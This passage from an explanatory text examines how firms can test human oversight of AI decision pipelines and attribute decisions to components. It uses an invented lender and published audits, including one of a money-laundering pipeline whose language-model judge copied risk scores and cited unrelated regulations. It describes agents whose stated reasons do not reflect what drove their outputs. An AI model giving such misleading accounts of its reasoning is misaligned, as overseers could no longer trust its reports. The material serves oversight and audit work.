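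In a case study of lending, HIIG, a German internet research institute, found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases, which supports a narrower role of this kind. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the EU's AI Act, gives another reason to keep people involved, because it treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. An underwriter might listen to an applicant's explanation even if this doesn't improve the lender's predictions, but an underwriter who never opens the file contributes neither accuracy nor empathy.

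The design of the screen matters too. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance on AI, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone. The lender could therefore show the agent's income figure beside the payslip it came from, so that Lindqvist can compare them in a few seconds.

Green's objection still applies to a redesigned task if nobody tests it. A lender that adds training, guidance and a better screen is still only promising that its underwriters will catch mistakes until it can show that they do.

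### Time per case

The easiest test uses times the lender already records. Suppose the median logged time for Lindqvist's cases is 40 seconds, against the 14.4 minutes available. In 40 seconds, she could read about 160 words at a normal speed, which might cover the agent's reasons but not a payslip and three months of bank statements.

However, a median of 40 seconds doesn't show that Lindqvist rushed every case. If half of her 500 cases took 40 seconds or less, those 250 took under three of her 120 hours. She could have spent an average of 28 minutes on each of the others, perhaps phoning employers about unclear incomes. The lender has to check which cases were quick. If most of those were proposed refusals, she is doing what the ICO's hiring manager did with the red candidates.

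Very short times can show that nobody read the documents, provided the log is right. The log might miss work that Lindqvist did on paper or before she opened the decision screen. Long times prove much less, since a file can stay open when nobody is reading it.

### Override rate

Lenders often point to overrides as evidence that people are in control. The rate depends on three things:

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

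Here *e* is the share of the agent's recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the share of those that the underwriter catches, and *f* is the share of correct recommendations that the underwriter overrides. The lender can count the overrides, but it can't work out *c* from that number alone. The table gives an example with two underwriters who never override a correct recommendation (*f* = 0).

| | Good agent, attentive underwriter | Poor agent, inattentive underwriter |
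|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations in 500 cases | 10 (2%) | 60 (12%) |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 9 (90%) | 9 (15%) |
| Override rate | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Mistakes that get through | 1 | 51 |

A low override rate could mean that the agent's recommendations are good or that the underwriter hardly checks them. To find out which, the lender needs an independent estimate of how often the agent is wrong. T. Moreau, the reviewer, could provide one by deciding a random sample of files without seeing the agent's recommendations. Later repayments help only with approved loans, because the lender can't learn whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

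A high rate isn't reassuring either. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment often departed from the AI's advice and earned no more than those who worked without it. The rate can still help the lender decide when to investigate. If it falls from 8% to 1% in a month when the agent hasn't changed, the lender should find out why.

### Agreement by reviewer and by time of day

Comparing the seven underwriters gives more information, as long as the lender assigns cases at random. Suppose six of them override about 10% of recommendations. A seventh who worked the same way would have about 50 overrides in 500 cases, and usually between 37 and 63. If the seventh has only five, chance is not a plausible explanation.

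The underwriter who differs from the other six may still be the best one, if the others override good recommendations for no good reason. If all seven click "confirm" without reading, they will agree with the agent and with each other, so comparing them will not reveal the problem.

The lender can also compare the same person's decisions at different hours. If Lindqvist overrides 12% of recommendations before noon and 3% after 4 p.m., she may be tired or hurrying to clear her queue. But she may also leave the straightforward cases until last. To rule out that explanation, the software would have to present the cases in random order.

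### A judgement recorded before the advice

A more direct method is to hide the agent's recommendation until the underwriter has entered a provisional decision. The software then shows the recommendation and records the final decision separately. If Lindqvist had already reached the same answer independently, her agreement with the agent is no longer evidence that she deferred to it.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) used this approach with medical experts who estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 560 assessments with AI advice, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. They corrected a wrong first answer in 29 of these cases and changed a right one to a wrong one in 38. The study reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, which is 38 divided by 560. But the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong,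 so the risk that wrong advice would overturn a correct judgement must have been higher.

Time pressure left that 7% about the same but seemed to make the resulting errors larger. A lender that counted only changed decisions could miss such an effect, so it should also compare the amounts that underwriters approve.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that deciding first also reduces over-reliance, so the method can improve decisions as well as test them. It takes little time if the lender uses it on a sample. If a provisional decision adds five minutes to each of 50 of Lindqvist's 500 cases, it takes about 3.5% of her monthly time.

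The underwriter has to take the provisional decision seriously. An underwriter in a hurry could enter "refuse" every time and wait for the agent's answer. An underwriter might also stick to a poor first answer to avoid looking inconsistent. The risk model's score is also advice, so the lender should hide it too. The method shows whether Lindqvist formed her own view, but not whether that view was right.

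### Planted errors

To find out whether underwriters catch mistakes, the lender can give them recommendations it knows are wrong. It could take old files, change the names, and have two senior underwriters agree on the right decision for each. Moreau would then add a wrong recommendation to each file and put the files in the normal queue. The underwriters should know that the lender runs such tests, but not which files are tests. The system must stop any letter from going out for these files.

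Dratsch and colleagues used this method in a medical experiment, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists assessed mammograms, and the researchers attached a deliberately wrong AI suggestion to 12 of 40 cases. With the wrong suggestions, inexperienced readers rated 19.8% of cases correctly, down from 79.7%, and very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. An impressive training record therefore doesn't establish that an underwriter will notice a bad recommendation.

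Suppose Lindqvist receives ten planted files a month for six months, 60 in total, and catches 27. Her catch rate is 27 ÷ 60 = 45%. Because 60 is a small sample, the lender should also calculate a 95% interval:

0.45 ± 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 ÷ 60) = 0.45 ± 0.126

She probably catches between about 32% and 58% of errors of this kind. If the lender had decided in advance to require 80%, she has clearly failed. A colleague who caught 45 of the 60, or 75%, would have an interval from about 64% to 86%, which includes 80%, so the lender would need more cases to tell whether that colleague met the requirement.

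If 4% of the 1,500 refusals proposed each month are wrong, that is 60 applicants. If all seven underwriters caught 45% of these errors, the lender would still wrongly refuse about 33 of the 60.

The lender also needs to plant correct recommendations, because an underwriter who overrode everything would catch all 60 errors. If Lindqvist overrides 27 of 60 wrong recommendations and 3 of 60 correct ones, she can often tell them apart. But if she also overrides 24 of the correct ones, she is doing little better than guessing.

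The result applies only to the kinds of error that Moreau planted. Underwriters may easily notice a missing digit in an income but overlook a forged bank statement. The test should therefore include problems the agent failed to flag, as well as bad advice. Planting errors also makes them more common than usual, which may keep people more alert than in ordinary work.

Sixty planted files per underwriter are enough to reveal a serious weakness but not to rank people. An underwriter who caught 33 might be no better than Lindqvist. The 420 files across all seven underwriters would give the team's catch rate to within about five percentage points, which is more useful for deciding whether the arrangement works.

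### What to record after a failed test

A failed test doesn't prove that Lindqvist ignored any particular file. She caught 27 errors, so she must have examined some cases. Relabelling all her refusals as "decided by `drafting-agent`" could replace one false statement with another. The agent also never had authority to refuse anyone.

The lender should keep the original entries and add new ones recording what it can establish. For a refusal that took 40 seconds, the added entry might read: "H. Lindqvist confirmed the agent's proposal. Payslip not opened. Independent review not established." It should link to the test result, with the number of planted files, the interval and the dates covered. If Lindqvist recorded her own view of a case before she saw the recommendation, the lender should note that in the entry, because it is good evidence that she considered the case.

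If the lender can't show that a person was meaningfully involved, it should treat the refusal as possibly solely automated and check whether it gave the applicant the safeguards the law requires. It should also have another underwriter reconsider the cases with the weakest evidence. From then on, it has to either change the work so that underwriters pass the test or stop describing these refusals as human decisions.

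The entry should also include Lindqvist's caseload. If R. Adeyemi, the head of underwriting, gave her 900 cases that month, readers of the record shouldn't conclude that Lindqvist alone was at fault.

### How measurement changes the work

Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they had cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica. A doctor who received one would have had little reason to open a patient's file. A minimum review time can also fail. If the invented lender requires at least five minutes per refusal, an underwriter can leave the file open and answer email. A target for overrides might lead people to change small details, or to reject good recommendations near the end of the month.

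Planted errors are harder to game, but underwriters may learn to recognise them. A file with an odd reference number or an unusually obvious mistake is easy to identify as a plant, and colleagues will warn each other. The catch rate then rises without any improvement in the ordinary work. Moreau should keep changing the files and compare the results with the mistakes found in the sample of real decisions.

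The lender can reduce these effects by keeping individual results out of pay decisions and league tables. It should still tell underwriters which planted errors they missed, since the professionals interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues had complained about the lack of feedback. The lender can also use the test to examine the job. For example, Adeyemi could cut the caseload from 500 to 400 for a few months, giving each underwriter 18 minutes per case. If the team then catches far more planted errors, the caseload was probably part of the problem.

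## Testing which program made the decision

The invented lender's drafting agent writes a reason for every refusal it proposes. "Income too low for the repayments" suggests that the agent compared the two figures. But the agent also sees the risk model's score, and it might propose a refusal whenever the score is low and then look for a reason in the file. The record would be the same either way. Asking the agent wouldn't establish which it did. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ranks an agent's own explanation as the weakest kind of evidence. A better test is to rerun the pipeline with one part changed and see whether the outcome changes.

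### An audit of a money-laundering pipeline

Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, applied this test to a pipeline that flags Bitcoin transactions for possible money laundering. One statistical model gives each transaction a risk score, and another scores the wallets (roughly, Bitcoin accounts) linked to it. Here a high score means high risk. Five other parts then handle the case:

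- An investigator agent gathers evidence about the transaction.
- A compliance agent retrieves clauses from regulations.
- A language model, called the judge, reads the evidence, the clauses and the transaction's score, and gives a verdict with reasons.
- A gate, also run on a language model, cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses don't support it.
- A fixed rule flags the transaction if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90, whatever the judge concluded.

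An analyst who opens a flagged case finds reasons, written by the judge, that cite regulations. The analyst could easily assume that the judge also flagged the transaction.

### Three measures of who decided

Before switching off any part of the pipeline, Chaughule and colleagues defined how it would behave when off. The judge would abstain, the gate would let every flag through, and the wallet rule would never fire.

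Whether a program caused a decision can depend on what turning it "off" means. Suppose the lender wants to know whether its risk model caused the 6,500 automatic approvals. The model caused all of them if "off" means that applications wait for a score, but none if it means that every applicant gets the median score, because that score is high enough for approval.

*Actual cause* concerns one case. The auditors change one part's output and hold the others fixed. If the outcome changes, that part is a *but-for* cause. This test fails when two parts each flagged the transaction, because changing either one's output alone doesn't change the outcome. The auditors use a broader definition by Halpern and Pearl, under which a part can also be a cause if it would make a difference after certain changes to other parts. A part's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number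 of other parts that must change before it makes a difference. In a committee that votes 11–0, five other members would have to switch before one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6.

*Shapley credit* covers many runs. Its original purpose in economics was to divide a surplus fairly among the producers who created it, according to the survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021). The auditors start with every part off and switch the parts on one at a time, noting how much each one changes the probability of a flag. Because the result depends on the order, they average over all orders. The credits add up to the total change in probability, and a part that prevents flags gets negative credit.

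The third measure, *mediation*, traces how an upstream score affects the outcome. Both the judge and a fixed rule use the transaction's score, and the rule allows a suspicious activity report only if the score is at least 0.70. The auditors can give the judge and the rule different scores. If the outcome changes when only the judge's score changes, the influence passes through the judge.

### One flag with two sufficient causes

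The first two measures can give different answers for the same pipeline. Take a rule that always flags and a judge that flags with probability 0.4, where either flag is enough. There are two orders in which to switch them on:

| Order | Rule adds | Judge adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule first | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Judge first | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley credit) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If both the rule and the judge flagged a case, removing the rule changes the decision only if the judge's flag is also removed, so *k* = 1 and the rule's responsibility is one half. The judge's responsibility is also one half, for the same reason. If only the rule flagged the case, the rule's responsibility is 1 and the judge's is 0.

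The answers differ because the credit covers every run, including the 60% in which the judge did not flag. The rule's average responsibility over all runs equals its credit in this example (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8), but the two aren't equal in general. In the 11–0 vote, each voter has a Shapley credit of 1/11 but a responsibility of 1/6, so the eleven responsibilities add up to almost 2. *AUDITA* (2026), which describes another method for auditing groups of agents, stresses that degrees of responsibility are not shares. If a payment needs two approvals, each approver is a but-for cause with responsibility 1 but would get half the credit.

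A decision record should state which program caused that particular decision. Writing a Shapley credit such as "judge, 0.2" beside a transaction that only the rule flagged would be false. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* points out that the fraction itself may mean little, though it can rank causes by importance. A plain entry such as "rule and judge both flagged; either was sufficient" would be clearer. The Shapley credit belongs with the test results for that version of the pipeline, where the firm can use it to decide whether to keep a part.

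Shapley credit and responsibility also disagreed in Chaughule and colleagues' own pipeline. They tried a variant of the wallet rule that could clear a flag when all the linked wallets had low scores. In eight instances the gate had already cancelled every flag, so the rule had nothing to clear, yet it received a Shapley credit of −1/6. That credit came from one of the six possible orders, in which the rule is switched on after the judge but before the gate and does clear the flag. The rule's responsibility in the actual cases was zero, so an investigator who relied on Shapley credit would have blamed a rule that had no effect.

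### What decided the 120 cases

The main test used 80 legitimate transactions and 40 harder cases with links to suspicious wallets. Only 8 of the 40 were themselves illicit. With every part working, the pipeline flagged a case with an average probability of 0.587, which divides as follows:

| Cases | Wallet rule | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 legitimate transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
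| 40 harder cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

The wallet rule accounts for about 94% of the total. All of the judge's credit comes from legitimate transactions, where every flag is a false alarm, and the gate cancelled most of those flags. The judge flagged none of the harder cases. The program that wrote the reasons therefore had almost no part in the flags an analyst would most want explained.

This doesn't mean the wallet rule worked well. It fired on only 4 of the 8 illicit transactions. The rule also produced every flag in a separate test on later transactions, where the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 legitimate ones. That difference could easily be due to chance.

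### A judge that returned no verdict

At first the judge seemed to do nothing because Chaughule and colleagues had not set the maximum length of text it could read. The server applied its own limit and cut off longer prompts without warning. When they repeated the test with a limit of about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the judge returned no verdict in 70% of the 120 cases. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it returned a verdict in every case.

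The pipeline kept flagging transactions because the wallet rule didn't depend on the judge, so someone who checked only the final results could have missed the fault. The fault also distorted the attribution. With the shorter limit, the judge's credit was indistinguishable from zero, and the gate's credit changed from negative to positive.

The invented lender could have the same problem if an applicant submits unusually long bank statements. It should store the prompt as the model received it, after any truncation, and alert the operator, D. Hall, when the share of missing answers rises.

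### A judge that copied the score

The auditors tested what the judge relied on when it did answer by showing it each of 76 sets of evidence twice, first with a risk score of 0.10 and then with 0.90. Some sets described obvious violations or obviously lawful conduct, so any reader could tell when the score was wrong. The deployed judge, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, followed the wrong score in 96% of calls. Qwen2.5 14B did so in 42%, and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B in 16%.

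This happened partly because the instructions had the judge match its verdict to a risk level based on the score. When the auditors instead described the score as an uncertain estimate, changing the score altered far fewer verdicts in these plain-language cases. It altered 48% of verdicts for the deployed judge and between 5% and 10% for the three other models tested.

For real Bitcoin transactions, the evidence was mostly anonymous numbers. With the original instructions, all four models followed the score every time, so they didn't provide a second opinion. Chaughule and colleagues point out that following the score was not irrational, because it came from a fairly good detector and the models couldn't interpret the rest of the evidence.

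The third measure showed that the copying had little effect in this pipeline. The judge never flagged a transaction when it saw a score of 0.1 and always did at 0.9, yet the probability of a final flag changed by only 0.037. The gate cancelled nearly all the judge's flags, and the wallet rule decided the rest. For suspicious activity reports, the score affected the outcome mainly through the fixed threshold of 0.70.

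The quotations from regulations were no better as evidence. The auditors kept the facts of each violation but replaced the relevant clauses with clauses about a different kind of laundering. With the score hidden, the deployed judge still flagged 90% of the violations, compared with 100% under the right clauses. In 50 of its 123 flags under the wrong clauses, it quoted one of those clauses word for word. The pipeline's citation check accepted all these quotations because it tested only whether the words appeared in the retrieved text. A similar check at the lender would accept a car loan refusal that accurately quoted the mortgage policy.

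### Hiding the score

An obvious remedy is to hide the score from the judge. Chaughule and colleagues removed every score from the judge's prompt and ran the wallet rule separately. If the judge and the rule disagreed, or the gate didn't support a flag, the case went to a person.

The Llama judge then flagged all 120 cases, which suggests that it had left some unflagged earlier only because their scores were low. Qwen2.5 14B did better, but it flagged 72% of legitimate transactions with high hidden scores and 37% of those with low hidden scores. Since its input didn't include the scores, the two groups must have differed in some other way.

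The likely source was the investigator agent, which had seen the score while gathering the evidence. The number of wallets it looked up, the errors its tools returned, and whether it reached its step limit all helped predict which group a case belonged to. A classifier using only features like these ranked a high-score case above a low-score one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

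The redesign also created more work for people, because the share of legitimate cases sent to them rose from 50% to 100% with Llama and from 57% to 73% with Qwen. But all 8 illicit transactions now reached a person, compared with fewer than half before.

At the invented lender, the intake agent gathers the documents before the risk model calculates a score, so the original file can't reveal the score. But the drafting agent may request more documents after seeing the score. If it requests extra bank statements only when the score is low, any file that contains them reveals a low score. To test a version of the drafting agent that can't see the score, the lender should give that version the original file, or have an agent that hasn't seen the score choose the extra documents.

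### How far the findings apply

The 94% figure comes from one pipeline, and another could easily produce a different result. The judge was a small open model, much weaker than the best models of late 2026, and larger models in the same tests relied less on the score when the evidence was readable. The main test had only 8 illicit transactions. The auditors wrote the plain-language cases themselves, and no compliance officers confirmed the right answers. One of the investigator's tools also returned information derived from the correct labels in 17 of 154 investigations, although removing it changed only one outcome.

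The auditors also briefly checked two other published pipelines and found a similar pattern, again using a small Llama model in place of the original models. In OCR-APT, a statistical model selects suspicious computer activity and a language model writes a report on it. The auditors gave the language model 26 samples, 18 of them harmless, and it reported all 26 as attacks. In RiskTagger, a language model grades how suspicious a cryptocurrency address is, but the program turns every grade into the same label. Rerunning identical inputs changed the grade for 21 of 40 addresses but almost never changed the label.

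Anyone who read RiskTagger's code could have predicted the second result without an experiment. A firm should therefore work out what it can tell from its system's design before running tests. The lender needs to test what led the drafting agent to recommend a refusal, but not whether the agent itself refused an applicant, because the database blocks it from doing so.

### Asking a language model to read the log

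Rerunning a pipeline takes work, so developers often give the log of a failed task to a language model instead and ask which agent went wrong and at which step. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this method in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* on 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The right answer was the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the task succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours marking these steps and were unsure about 15–30% of them.

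Giving the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, with the right answer in 53.5% of failures on average. Showing it the log one step at a time worked best for finding the step, but was right in only 14.2%. On the longest logs, every method missed almost all of the steps.

Several groups have since improved on this. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a new set of failures and supplied all of each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried newer models on part of the original set. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) had a model trace how an error spread before choosing a step. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program on failures with known causes.

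| Work | Failures tested | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Original set, average | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | New set, complete logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Original set, automatically built systems | Not reported | 45–50% |
| Liao and colleagues | Original set, automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Original set, hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
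| Duan and colleagues | Natural failures | Not reported | 27.1% |
| Duan and colleagues | Deliberately planted errors | 14.9 points above a rival method | 90.9% |

The models Zhao and colleagues tested included GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, so even recent models missed about half of the steps. A model can also name the right agent partly by luck. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports that one model named the right agent in 59.8% of failures on the hand-built system but the right step in only 6.9%, and concludes that the model often blamed the right agent for the wrong reason.

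The 90.9% figure for planted errors is probably misleading. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planting an error can leave traces that reveal it. In one group of 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so a rule that picked the last step with reasoning was right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on those logs were right 99.7–100% of the time, but their accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

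Some failures may have no single step that caused them. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, reran 596 failures and could confirm a decisive step in only 66. In most of the others, the agent had stopped before finishing the task. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), a paper on losses caused by financial agents, cites an argument that a failure often has several plausible explanations, and that researchers treat one as uniquely correct because of how they build their tests.

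Reading logs is therefore useful for deciding where to look first, but it is too unreliable to support an entry in a decision record. These studies also cover only failures, while the lender must be able to show who decided each refusal, including the correct ones.

### What to store for a rerun

A decision record already identifies the actors and their versions, but a rerun needs more detail. Ren and colleagues reviewed research on trading agents and found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. The lender should also keep:

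- the complete text each program received, including any score;
- the documents and tool responses as they were at the time;
- the settings actually used, such as the text limit and the software version;
- each program's original output, before other software converted it into a verdict;
- every attempt, including failed ones, with links to the steps that used the result.

The original output matters because software may fill in a missing answer. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes a test system that entered "investigate" or "quarantine", depending on the task, whenever it couldn't find a decision in an agent's text. The logs did not distinguish these entries from real decisions. If the lender's software did the same with "decline", a drafting agent that returned nothing would appear to have recommended a refusal.

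The links between files matter too. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), an automated auditor could replay all 44 decisions when the files were linked and arranged by stage, but none when the same files were in no particular order.

When the lender reruns a case, it should normally give the agent the stored documents and tool responses. If the agent fetches a new bank statement instead, the test shows what the agent would recommend today, not why it recommended a refusal in April. If the agent asks for something it didn't request the first time, the lender should mark the run as different rather than invent a response. The lender should run all these tests on a separate copy of the system so that no letters go out.

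A single rerun isn't enough, because language models can give different answers to the same input. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs in 84% of cases, but used the same tools in the same order in only 26%. Fixing the *seed*, a number that controls a program's random choices, doesn't guarantee the same answer. If an agent proposes a refusal with probability 0.9 each time, three runs all agree only 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), so one different answer doesn't prove the original record was wrong.

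The €12,000 loan from 14 April is a good case for a rerun. The drafting agent gave the misread income (€2,160 instead of €2,610) as its reason for proposing a refusal, but that income had also affected the score of 0.58, so it could have influenced the agent in two ways. The lender could run the agent 20 times under each of these conditions, with invented results:

| Income shown | Score shown | Refusals proposed in 20 runs |
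|---|---|---|
| €2,160 | 0.58 | 18 |
| €2,610 | 0.58 | 17 |
| €2,160 | 0.74 | 3 |

Here 0.74 is the score the risk model gives with the correct income. Correcting only the income hardly changes the recommendation, while correcting only the score nearly always reverses it. The agent gave the income as its reason but was following the score. If the second and third results were swapped, the stated reason would be well supported.

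The lender can't test H. Lindqvist, the underwriter, by rerunning the case, because she would remember it. The test covers only the agent's proposal, so the lender needs separate evidence of how she reached her decision.

### When a rerun is impossible

Many firms use language models that run on a supplier's computers. Ren and colleagues warn that suppliers update these models, so the version a firm tested may not be the one now running. If the supplier has withdrawn release 5.0 of the drafting agent's model, the lender can't repeat the April test, because running release 6.0 on the same file would show only what release 6.0 does.

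Some steps are still easy to check. The approval rules are fixed, so the lender can recalculate their result from the stored score and loan amount. If a program's output is missing, the lender can test each output that fits the rest of the record. Chaughule and colleagues did this because their earlier records contained the gate's result only when it had cancelled a flag. They calculated responsibility under each possible result and reported the range. If the wallet rule is a cause under every possible result, that finding doesn't depend on the missing entry.

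The lender can also prepare for a withdrawal. Each time it appoints a new version of the drafting agent, it can run that version on a fixed set of test files with altered scores and incomes, and keep the results. It could later show, for example, that changing the score changed the version's recommendation in 60% of the files. This would be useful evidence of how the version behaved, but it wouldn't prove what happened in one applicant's case. For stronger evidence, the lender could choose a model that it can store and run on its own computers, although that model might be less capable.

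If none of this settles the question, the lender should record what it knows: "`drafting-agent` proposed refusal; influence of the score not established." It shouldn't fill the gap with the agent's own explanation or another model's guess from the log.

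## Answering for a decision that is challenged

On 12 May the invented lender refuses an application for an €8,000 loan. The application scored 0.41, so under the lender's rules it went to an underwriter. The applicant writes to ask who refused it. The lender's database shows "declined" beside the login of H. Lindqvist, an underwriter, but this doesn't establish that she made the decision.

### Working back from the outcome

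The investigator should be someone who had no part in the decision. T. Moreau, the reviewer, would be suitable. R. Adeyemi, the head of underwriting, would not, because Adeyemi answers for the drafting agent and sets the underwriters' caseload. Moreau starts from the refusal letter and works backwards:

1. Freeze the records. The lender suspends automatic deletion and copies the logs, the decision record, the assignment register and the text each program received. It does this before anyone repairs the agent, because a repair could overwrite the version that made the proposal.
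2. Rebuild the sequence, from the letter to the decision, the recommendation, the score and the documents. If two systems disagree about a time, Moreau notes both.
3. Compare each act with the authority its actor held at that moment. Today's register may list different limits and different people.
4. Establish who decided. Moreau checks what Lindqvist opened and for how long, and reruns the agent to find out what led to its proposal.
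5. Ask who set up the arrangement. Somebody appointed the agent, approved its instructions and fixed the caseload, and Moreau needs to know what evidence they had at the time.

The investigation should continue after the fourth step, even though it has usually produced a name by then, so that Lindqvist can see the evidence and reply before Moreau reaches a finding.

### Four findings

| Finding | For the individual | For the firm | For the person affected |
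|---|---|---|---|
| An actor exceeded its authority | A person must explain the act and may face discipline; if a program acted, its accountable person explains | Block the act in future and look for other cases | Someone with authority decides the case again |
| An actor held a role it could not perform | No blame for what was impossible, though the firm can ask whether the person reported the problem | Whoever made the appointment explains it; the firm changes the job | Someone able to do the work decides the case again |
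| Everyone kept to their roles and the design was at fault | Whoever approved the design explains it | Correct the design and check every case it affected | A correction, including for people who never complained |
| The record cannot tell | No blame based on a guess | Accept the gap as the firm's own failure and repair the record | A new decision, without having to prove what happened |

One refusal can lead to more than one finding. Careless work by a capable person doesn't fit the table well unless the lender attaches conditions to authority. For example, the register could state that an underwriter may refuse a loan only after opening the applicant's documents. An underwriter who had time to read the documents but refused the loan without opening them would then have exceeded their authority. If they had only 40 seconds for each case, the second finding is fairer.

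People created and approved the design, so investigators who reach the third finding have to continue until they identify them. Firms may prefer this finding because it seems to leave nobody at fault.

### The responsibility gap

The fifth step assumes that somebody is responsible for the arrangement. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when machines learn, there may be nobody whom it would be just to hold responsible. The argument has five premises:

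1. People are responsible only for what they sufficiently control, which means that they know the relevant facts and can choose between suitable actions.
2. The programmer of a learning machine doesn't write the exact rules it follows and can't fully check them for errors.
3. A machine that keeps learning in use changes with its surroundings, and it makes mistakes as part of learning.
4. People often can't supervise the machine, because it works too fast, has information they lack, or would need an expert whom nobody can afford.
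5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

Machines will therefore cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower adjusts itself to the building's traffic and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The executive misses a meeting, which costs the company money. The manufacturer could not have predicted that delay.

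The usual reply is that the people who assign and supervise the machine are responsible. Even if nobody controlled the particular output, somebody chose to use the machine for that task, with those limits and checks. Matthias comes close to this reply in a footnote, where he accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. But he treats this as a separate issue and adds that there might have been no safer system to choose.

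Much of the argument doesn't apply to the invented lender. Its drafting agent doesn't learn between appointments, a refusal can wait until an underwriter has read the file, and the lender could do without the agent. The second premise still holds, because nobody at the lender can predict everything a language model will write.

A stronger objection to the reply is that choosing a system differs from making a particular mistake. Suppose Adeyemi tested the agent carefully, knew that about 4% of its proposed refusals were wrong, and gave the underwriters enough time to catch them. Adeyemi still couldn't have known which applicants the agent would get wrong. Matthias argues that such a statistic doesn't guarantee against errors, so it doesn't settle who is responsible.

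This is a good argument against blaming Adeyemi for one wrong refusal, but a much weaker one against requiring Adeyemi to explain it, because accountability in Bovens's sense doesn't depend on having foreseen the case. The lender can also compensate the applicant without finding anyone at fault. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Sometimes everybody has taken reasonable care and nobody deserves blame, but the applicant can still get an explanation and a new decision.

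### Blaming the nearest person

People can also make the opposite mistake and blame somebody who had little control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, named this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers attributed the accident mainly to human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects to judging their actions separately from the control room's design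 and the managers' decisions.

The rules for a system can have the same effect. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. If the lender said that the drafting agent "only recommends", every wrong refusal would likewise be an underwriter's mistake by definition.

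Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses, and investigators traced the fault to its software. The technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and the press reported the accidents only after months of inquiry. Elish studied public perceptions of a few selected accidents, so the work doesn't show how common moral crumple zones are. Investigators can use it as a reminder to ask what the person knew, how long they had and whether they could have changed the outcome.

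Those questions have mixed answers in the case of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's software was driving, and the person in the driver's seat was the safety operator, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. According to Elish, the software failed to recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's own safety features were switched off while the software was in control. Tempe's police chief nevertheless said early on that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the operator.

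The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against their complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. They charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

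The safety driver could have watched the road, so this is only partly a case of a moral crumple zone. But she was the only one criminally punished, although the official findings also criticised Uber. In the table's terms, she failed to do what her role required, and Uber was also at fault for setting up that role badly.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how hard it is to work back from an outcome when officials have left gaps in the record. From 2015 to 2019 the government used the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. It relied on *income averaging*, which spread a person's income evenly over a period. Suppose someone earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits. Averaging would treat them as earning A$500 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which they had earned nothing. They would then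 appear to owe money.

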